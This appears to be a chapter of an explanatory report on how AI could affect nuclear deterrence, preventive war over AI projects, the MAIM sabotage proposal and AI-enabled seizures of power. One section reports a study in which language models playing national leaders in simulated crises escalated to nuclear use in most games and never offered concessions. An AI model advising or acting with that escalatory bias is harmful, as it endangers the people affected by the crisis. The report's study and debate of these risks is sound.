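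The number of weapons that would survive therefore matters more than the number a country owns. In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the United States' population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

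Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also put missiles on trucks. An attacker would have to destroy or disable all of a rival's weapons almost at once, because the rival could retaliate with any that survived. Silos are easy to find, but a country that detects incoming missiles can launch its own from their silos before the attack lands, a policy known as launch on warning.

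### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). To make submarines vulnerable, AI would have to pick out each one's faint traces from the noise of an ocean and keep track of it until the attack.

In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described how AI might help find submarines. Software would combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that might detect a submarine's wake. Underwater drones would patrol the oceans to fill gaps in coverage. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellites with lasers, which might detect submarines within 200 metres of the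 surface in clear weather.

A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Suppose software examines 10,000 sounds a day, ten of which come from submarines. If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, it reports about 100 submarines that don't exist. Defenders can make this worse by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines near home, where mines, aircraft and warships can protect them. They can install new sensors there much more easily than in a distant ocean. Stefanick therefore expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

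In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only one of the proposed methods, using AI to process passive sonar data, improves detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Submarines could still become vulnerable temporarily. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic.

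### Tracking mobile launchers

Countries hide truck-mounted missiles in tunnels and under bridges, and move them at night or under cloud cover. AI is better suited to finding these missiles than to finding submarines, because satellites and other sources probably already provide more data than human analysts can examine, and military parades supply plenty of pictures for training software.

Faster tracking would also let the attacker use fewer warheads. If a satellite saw a mobile launcher 30 minutes ago and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the sighting is only five minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 35 square kilometres, which is far easier to bombard.

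The same arithmetic also works in the defender's favor, since doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area of either circle. Other countermeasures are just as simple, such as hanging nets over roads or building decoy trucks. In a crisis the defender could also shoot down satellites, though that would be very provocative. *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that cheap countermeasures make satellite radar unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously. *The Standstill Conundrum*, however, warns that new sensors and data analysis could leave states unable to guarantee retaliation.

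### Missile defence

An attacker that could shoot down missiles wouldn't need a perfect first strike. But its defences would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell the warheads from the decoys and hit the warheads. AI could help with the tracking and sorting, and might design lighter interceptors. However, it would need good data on the rival's decoys, and the rival has a strong incentive to hide that data or falsify it during tests.

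Cost has been as big an obstacle to missile defence as physics. In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival had no such help, the defence would win. Missile defence is far from that point today. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

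During the Cold War the superpowers came to see good missile defences as dangerous, because a country that felt protected might strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that they responded with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both sides vulnerable. The United States later withdrew, which Fearon thinks contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. A country facing perfect missile defences could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

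### Cyberattacks on command and control

Even weapons that survive are useless if nobody can order their launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that the United States uses more than 200 separate systems to detect attacks and send orders. To disable this command system, AI would have to find flaws in secret and heavily guarded networks, stay inside them unnoticed, and then shut down enough of them at once.

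Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible and the most uncertain of the ways AI might threaten command and control. AI will almost certainly help defenders too, and it is unclear which side will gain more. The defender can disconnect important networks from the outside world, run backups on different software and send orders in codes printed on paper. An attacker can't rehearse on the real target, because a failed rehearsal would look like the start of a war. The effects of a successful attack would probably be temporary, so its main use would be to give missiles time to arrive.

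Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an instruction to retaliate.

### How many surviving warheads are enough

Suppose a country is counting on 200 warheads to survive an attack, and AI raises the share that the attacker can destroy in a first strike from 50% to 95%. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows how many warheads would then reach their targets on average, depending on the attacker's missile defences.

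| Share of remaining warheads that defences stop | 50% destroyed first | 95% destroyed first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Half | 50 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |

AI has made the attacker ten times as successful by this measure, but an attacker without missile defences can still expect to lose up to ten cities, which few political goals would justify. Even in the bottom right-hand corner, the attacker would have to accept an average of one nuclear explosion on its own territory.

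Averages can be misleading, though, because a leader would care most about the chance of escaping retaliation completely. If each of the 200 warheads had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that none survived would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the warheads were divided equally among ten submarines, each with an independent 95% chance of being found and sunk, the chance that none survived would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a single tracking method had a 95% chance of exposing all the warheads to destruction and otherwise exposed none, the chance would be 95%. The average number of survivors is ten in all three cases. Countries therefore gain a lot by hiding weapons in several different ways, so that one breakthrough can't expose them all.

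*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Let π be the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, V the value of success and D the damage from retaliation. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, and assuming that waiting means peace, a strike pays only if

πV > (1 − π)D, so V > D(1 − π)/π

If an attacker had a 60% chance of avoiding retaliation, the gain from a first strike would have to be worth at least two thirds of the damage retaliation would cause. With a 95% chance, it would have to be worth only about a nineteenth of that damage. A small surviving force can therefore deter an attack over almost anything, but it deters less well as the attacker becomes more confident of avoiding retaliation.

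### Fearon's case that countermeasures would hold

Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He considers what such a system couldn't do rather than what it might invent, because someone free to imagine any power can always imagine one that defeats every defence. He says it couldn't break the laws of physics, predict a general's private coin toss, or forecast exactly how a very complex event would turn out.

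A disarming strike is that kind of event. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned, the first time, against an enemy trying to make them fail. Nobody can test this realistically. An AI could run simulations, but neither it nor its owners could check whether they were right. Lalwani similarly asks whether a president would believe an AI that reported with certainty the location of all of China's nuclear weapons.

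This part of the argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the defender having good AI. But it is limited, because an attacker could test some parts of its plan. A navy could follow submarines for years in peacetime and check its tracking against other intelligence, which would give it good reason to trust that part of the plan.

Some of Fearon's countermeasures are less convincing. Choosing a submarine's movements at random makes them unpredictable, but it doesn't hide the submarine from sensors that can already detect it. Hiding bombs in a rival's cities might preserve deterrence, but someone could find or steal one, and its discovery could start a war.

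Fearon concedes that mind control of officials would defeat his argument, though he thinks a country facing that would have even bigger problems. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces. He expects the threatened country to respond by improving its forces, which would be expensive and might create new dangers. On balance, he worries more about AI helping terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

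### Whether new weapons could outrun the countermeasures

The usual reply to the argument that nuclear states would adapt is that countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up weapons research, a rival could find new ways to defeat these submarines and warheads faster than a nuclear state can modify them.

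Pimpale argues that an attacker may not need new science. Watching every ocean by satellite and keeping tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit have been impractical mainly because they cost too much, and he thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. Very accurate missiles with small warheads might also cut deaths in a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken leaders' moral objections to launching one.

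Pimpale's figures make the tenfold reduction look optimistic. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, making and launching the products accounts for 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration account for the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require the cost of making and launching the products to fall by about 70% to 80%. Some of that cost is office work and overpriced components, as Pimpale says, but the rest includes welding, metal and fuel.

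The attacker would also face delays, because it would need to build factories and launch sites. Its rivals would see thousands of satellites going up, and could meanwhile put out decoys, disperse their trucks and send more submarines to sea, none of which requires advanced AI. The reply is therefore strongest for hacking, where an attacker might need only new software, and for a very sudden jump in AI capabilities. Lalwani accepts that such a jump "could really change the calculus".

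### How fear alone could start a war

In another chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. If Chinese leaders became convinced that American AI would soon make their missiles worthless, they might act on that belief even if Fearon were right. (They might, for example, attack the AI projects themselves, which is the subject of the next section.)

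The formula above assumed that a leader who waits gets peace. A frightened leader doesn't assume that. Suppose a leader thinks there is a probability q that the rival will strike first, and that being struck would be as bad as suffering retaliation. Even if victory itself is worth nothing, striking first looks better when

1 − π < q

Striking first looks better than waiting when the chance of a failed strike is smaller than the chance of being attacked. If a strike has a 60% chance of success, the leader would need to think an attack was at least 40% likely. If AI raised the chance of success to 95%, a 5% likelihood would be enough. Each side may also know that the other is doing the same calculation, which gives both more reason to suspect an attack.

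Countries usually have less drastic options than attacking. One is to launch on warning, so that an enemy's missiles hit empty silos. But this leaves leaders very little time to find out whether a warning is real. Pimpale notes that a missile launched from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. The other side may then mistake their preparations for the start of an attack.

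Something like this happened in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. The Soviet government had been using a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that bias contributed to the scare.

Mueller is fairly optimistic that deterrence will keep working, because leaders seldom knowingly take huge risks when they go to war. He advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology will do for its army. But he admits that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investors.

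### Automated launch and pledges of human control

A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might let a machine order the retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the national leadership. In 2019 the American defence writers Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" for the same reason.

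If retaliation is automated, leaders know it will follow even if they die, so they have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Automation also makes the threat more credible, because no person has to decide to carry it out. But the system could mistake an earthquake, a broken sensor's reading or a hacker's forgery for a nuclear attack, and nobody would have a chance to stop it from retaliating. A better AI would make fewer mistakes, but its developers would have no data from real nuclear wars to train it on.

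Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow it, since automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to it.

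A promise to keep a human "in the loop" covers only the final decision. If an AI system collects the evidence, concludes that missiles are coming and recommends a response, a president with ten minutes to decide may simply approve it. The Irregular Warfare Center says that the United States, Russia and China are all adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure but have not agreed on what meaningful human control would require.

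### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of themselves, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

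Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of games. The models used nuclear weapons less often, but still in a very high percentage of games. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
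| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats also usually failed, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

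GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A model that seems restrained in an ordinary safety test might therefore be dangerous in a crisis, when time is short. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused all of the change.

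The study can't show that AI is more warlike than people, because no humans played the same game. Payne also told the models what sort of leaders they were, including one with a high tolerance for risk, and losing a city in the game had no real consequences for them. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare models with people, and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

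AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* responds to such studies by arguing that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch. That seems right for now, but governments may well ask models for advice. A model that never suggests a concession could make a crisis worse even if a person makes every decision.

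## Preventive attack and the proposal for deterrence by sabotage

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, not because its enemy is about to strike. If the leaders of a nuclear power thought a rival's AI project would soon make their weapons worthless, they might destroy the rival's data centres while they still could. Some researchers propose using this fear to promote stability, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival that rushes to build superintelligence. Critics doubt that states could detect such an effort in time, stop it, or keep the conflict from spreading.

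### Why a declining state might attack

War harms both sides, so two states that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree to that outcome without fighting. In a 1995 article, "Rationalist explanations for war", Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides or exaggerates its strength. Another is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise later, though it may be sincere today.

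Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would give the winner the whole prize for good and cost each side c. The two are equally strong today, so war now is worth 5 − c to each. But one of them expects its chance of winning to fall to p next year.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. From next year, it need only offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 9p − c. (The declining state never gets less than zero after this year, because it can give up the prize without a fight.) As long as fighting next year would still be worth something, waiting is worth at most

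1 + 9p − c

If the declining state's chance falls by 5 points, to 45%, waiting is worth up to 5.05 − c. This is slightly more than 5 − c, so the two states can reach a deal. If its chance falls by 10 points, to 40%, waiting is worth at most 4.6 − c, so war is better. War becomes the better choice when the fall exceeds about 5.6 points.

With c = 1 and a 10-point fall, war is worth 4 to each state, while sharing the prize equally for ten years would give each of them 5. The rising state would be willing to promise to share. But next year the declining state could expect only 2.6 from a war, so the rising state would have no reason to leave it the promised 4.5. The declining state therefore fights now, because war is worth 4 and it can count on at most 3.6 by waiting.

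A slower shift can avoid war. If the same 10-point fall came in two yearly steps of 5 points, waiting would be worth up to 5.05 − c in the first year, compared with 5 − c for war, and up to 4.2 − c in the second, compared with 4.05 − c for war. The rising state could therefore offer enough to prevent war in both years. This is why a sudden jump in AI capabilities would be more dangerous than a steady rise of the same size.

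If c is more than 4, war now is worth less than 1. The declining state can get 1 this year by waiting, even if it gets nothing afterwards, so waiting is better however large the shift. In a nuclear war c would surely be more than 4, which is the main reason to think that nuclear powers wouldn't fight over AI.

The example is less reassuring if its assumptions are wrong. In it, the worst result of waiting is losing the prize, but a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy it would have far more to lose by waiting, and might risk even a terrible war. Leaders might also think c is small because they believe they could bomb a few data centres without starting a nuclear war.

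### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios for a preventive war and concluded that its probability is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

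The example above suggests one reason for that second finding. Suppose the state with the monopoly has an 80% chance of winning a war, which will fall to 50% when its rival catches up. War now is worth 8 − c and waiting at most 5.5 − c. War is better unless c is more than 7, whereas a cost of 4 was enough to keep the peace when the two states started level. The leader has more to lose by waiting and a better chance of winning if it attacks now. So war might remain a danger after one state wins the race, and the winner might be the one to attack.

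The revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* lists the factors that affect the risk of such an attack: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, its downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit for whoever gets it first.

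Supporters of a race also want leaders to hold those beliefs. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that people who work on AI policy may make officials more willing to attack by explaining how powerful AI could become. Clark doesn't think this is a simple argument for keeping quiet. Officials who first learned of the danger during a crisis would have less time to think about it.

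Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to end a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

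Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, while fighting the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The policy debate now also includes a very different kind of attack, in which one nuclear power strikes another to stop an AI project. The analyst Jacob Stokes has written that the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres, even preventively, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI.

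### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive.) Under MAIM, states don't make aggressive bids to dominate the world through AI because they expect their rivals to sabotage any such project before it succeeds.

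MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but while nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM doesn't need a second-strike capability, and that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who was behind it.

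The trigger is a project that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without people. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists human researchers. A rival would have reason to fear a recursion because it might give one country overwhelming power, or produce a superintelligence that nobody controls, which would also threaten that country's allies.

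The response is a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage it, for example by spoiling a training run.
3. The state launches open cyberattacks on the project or its infrastructure.
4. It attacks data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would not have to reach the top of the escalation ladder. Each step is meant to show how worried the state is and give its rival a chance to back down.

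Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. Advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have poor security, that the supply chains for chips are fragile, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a project down. Intelligence agencies also need little persuading, since spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology are already part of their job.

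TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same proposal more cautiously, suggesting that states "may soon enter" this kind of deterrence. That seems closer to the truth, because although states can already sabotage AI projects, a threat deters a government only if the government knows about it and believes it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the original paper doesn't make clear whether it predicts that states will behave this way or recommends that they do.

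The proposal for deterrence by sabotage is partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss which AI projects they would consider intolerable, build data centres away from cities, and let others inspect those data centres. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to race ahead.

MAIM could ease the commitment problem by giving a declining state a less harmful alternative to war. In the example with c = 1 and a 10-point fall, war was worth 4 and waiting at most 3.6. If sabotage lowers the state's payoff by 0.3 and is sure to keep the two states equally strong, it is worth up to 4.2, so it is better than war. But if it works only with probability s, and failure would leave no time to fight, it is worth at most 3.3 + 0.9s, so it is better than war only if s is above about 78%. Unreliable sabotage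 might therefore leave leaders as willing to fight as before.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reduces the argument to three claims. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. The second is that China therefore sabotages the American project or threatens to, and the third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Each claim assumes the previous ones are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true on that assumption, deterrence would have about a 34% chance of working this way.

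### Finding a red line that states can see

Deterrence needs a red line, meaning an act that will bring a response. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets out three requirements for a red line. A rival must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, others must be able to see the rival cross it, and everyone must know where it is.

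A nuclear attack meets these requirements well. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can see missiles coming and usually knows who launched them. AI research has no comparably clear moment, because a laboratory might hand over a tenth of its research to AI, then a fifth, then half, and no single step would seem worth a war. Scholars of deterrence call this kind of gradual advance "salami slicing".

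Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable", and governments could keep talking about which developments worry them.

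This is a good answer to the demand for an exact threshold, but it doesn't address whether outsiders could tell that the threshold had been crossed. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack brought down the American power grid, but a laboratory could begin fully automated research without any outwardly visible change.

MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But until the inspections begin, a state can't easily tell whether its rival has crossed the line, so it doesn't know when to carry out the threat. To get inspectors in, it might have to threaten AI projects that aren't dangerous, or targets that have nothing to do with AI.

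### What fast and scattered development does to visibility

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are imperfect signs of progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025. The company had used much less infrastructure than leading American developers, partly because it had better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images.

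States could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might think it was preparing a dash for superintelligence and sabotage the project for no reason. Or American spies might overlook an important new design until it was too late. China would also have a reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower. Spying could also raise tensions, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its ideas too.

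Developments in 2026 make it harder to place the red line. The share of certain research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help doubled between March and October, with no obvious day on which a rival could have objected. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data but could still give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would presumably be less certain. A rival government could also easily see OpenAI's public target date for an automated AI researcher as an announcement that the company intends to approach the red line.

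The faster AI research moves, the sooner intelligence about a rival goes out of date. If AI made research ten times as fast, and a spy's report took six weeks to lead to a decision, the rival would meanwhile have made more than a year of progress at the ordinary pace. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. MIRI notes that others find a much faster recursion plausible. Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a government would have to detect the recursion, convince itself that it was real, and decide whether to risk war within that time.

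Sabotage is also harder when development is scattered. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced AI, plus several in allied countries, and each may have several sites. Training works best when many thousands of chips are closely connected, but a company can run copies of a finished model in separate buildings to do AI research. From the outside, those buildings may look just like ones where models answer customers' questions.

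The largest data centres are still visible because they are enormous and use a great deal of electricity. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think that projects are probably easy to see and sabotage while the most advanced training needs so many chips. They warn that this could change, which would make deterrence unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help once development needs less centralisation or fewer chips, but Arnold objects that these tools may arrive after the dangerous moment has passed.

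### Whether sabotage would work well enough

A threat to stop a project by sabotage is convincing only if the sabotage would stop it. MIRI argues that most kinds would only delay it. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm physically damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI chips may be even harder to destroy in this way, because different companies run different types in different places and could switch them off when an attack began.

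MIRI also reports that teams playing the United States and China in simulated crises often secretly sabotage each other's AI projects. Both sides usually keep going, but more slowly. The games had a limited number of players, but they show how sabotage could become a routine setback in the race rather than a reason to leave it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project and hope for the best, because stopping would also mean losing the project.

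Let V be the gain from getting superintelligence first, q the probability that sabotage prevents it, and K whatever a state loses from a failed attempt beyond what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − q)V > qK

so deterrence works only if q is greater than V/(V + K). If K is zero, no chance of failure short of certainty is enough. If V is 100 and K is 5, sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time. If K is also 100, it would have to work only more than half the time. But to make K that large, the rival would have to threaten serious punishment, such as attacks on other industries or on the army. MIRI therefore expects a working version of MAIM to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

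Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. A determined state would have to divert money from research to protection. It might choose slower and safer methods than a recursion, because those would be less likely to provoke an attack. And if it pressed on anyway, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

Delay can also be valuable to a rival. If the laggard is three months behind, setting the leader back three months removes the lead. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model can serve the same purpose as damaging one, because both narrow the gap. These are sensible arguments for sabotage, but they support a more modest claim than the original proposal, because a state that can only slow its rival hasn't deterred it. The rival can also slow that state down in return.

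### Whether an attack could stay limited

MAIM also depends on a state being able to attack an AI project without starting a wider war, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. The 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. The comparison with Iran is weak here too, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

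Supporters and critics of the proposal also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase describes the pursuit of total dominance, and that stopping that pursuit is self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. For now, most governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. A leader who ordered such an attack would have to justify it with secret and probably disputed evidence.

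Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that many objections to MAIM are objections to the AI race itself. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed a theory of deterrence. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. In their view, agreed steps and regular talks would be safer than leaving each government to improvise.

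That depends on states remaining willing to be vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation against any attacker. They admit that this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. *Against racing to AGI* explains why it could be very unstable. If AI projects become resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, a worried rival loses its options between doing nothing and missile strikes, and can threaten only the strikes.

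Ordinary security creates the same difficulty. Barnett and Scher note that laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, but vulnerable enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. It is hard to see how anyone would deliberately achieve this level of security, or maintain it as AI changed what hackers and defenders could do. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high, the same as under an American national project to build superintelligence.

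### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Threats might also fail to stop sabotage from becoming normal. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game described in the section on racing China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or first strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in the model because of dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, and not because of better threats.

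Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war. Assurances face a commitment problem, because the leading state has to make promises that will still bind it when it is much stronger. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding commitments, but the technology may arrive only at the end of the transition, too late for a state that fears attack during it.

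Resilience doesn't depend on trusting a rival in the same way. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry better able to survive an attack, drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If an attack on American data centres would achieve little, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to panic in a crisis.

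Making data centres more resilient is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which would keep them vulnerable so that nobody dares to race. Resilience is the better remedy if the main danger is that a frightened state will attack in the hope of a quick success. But if the greater worry is that a well-protected state will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, hardening its data centres could give its rivals a reason to attack before the work is finished.

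## Seizing power with AI, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A lead in AI could also help someone take over their own country. Takeovers have always needed many soldiers, officials and engineers, and some have failed because those people refused to help. If AI systems could do their work, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might need only a few accomplices. Most proposed safeguards would limit what powerful people can do with AI. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government went to court over whether an AI company may set such limits.

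### Why takeovers have needed so many people

A coup is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of a country's elite to remove its head of government. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, political scientists who proposed a widely used version of this definition, counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. In a "self-coup", a leader already in office takes powers that belong to parliament or the courts.

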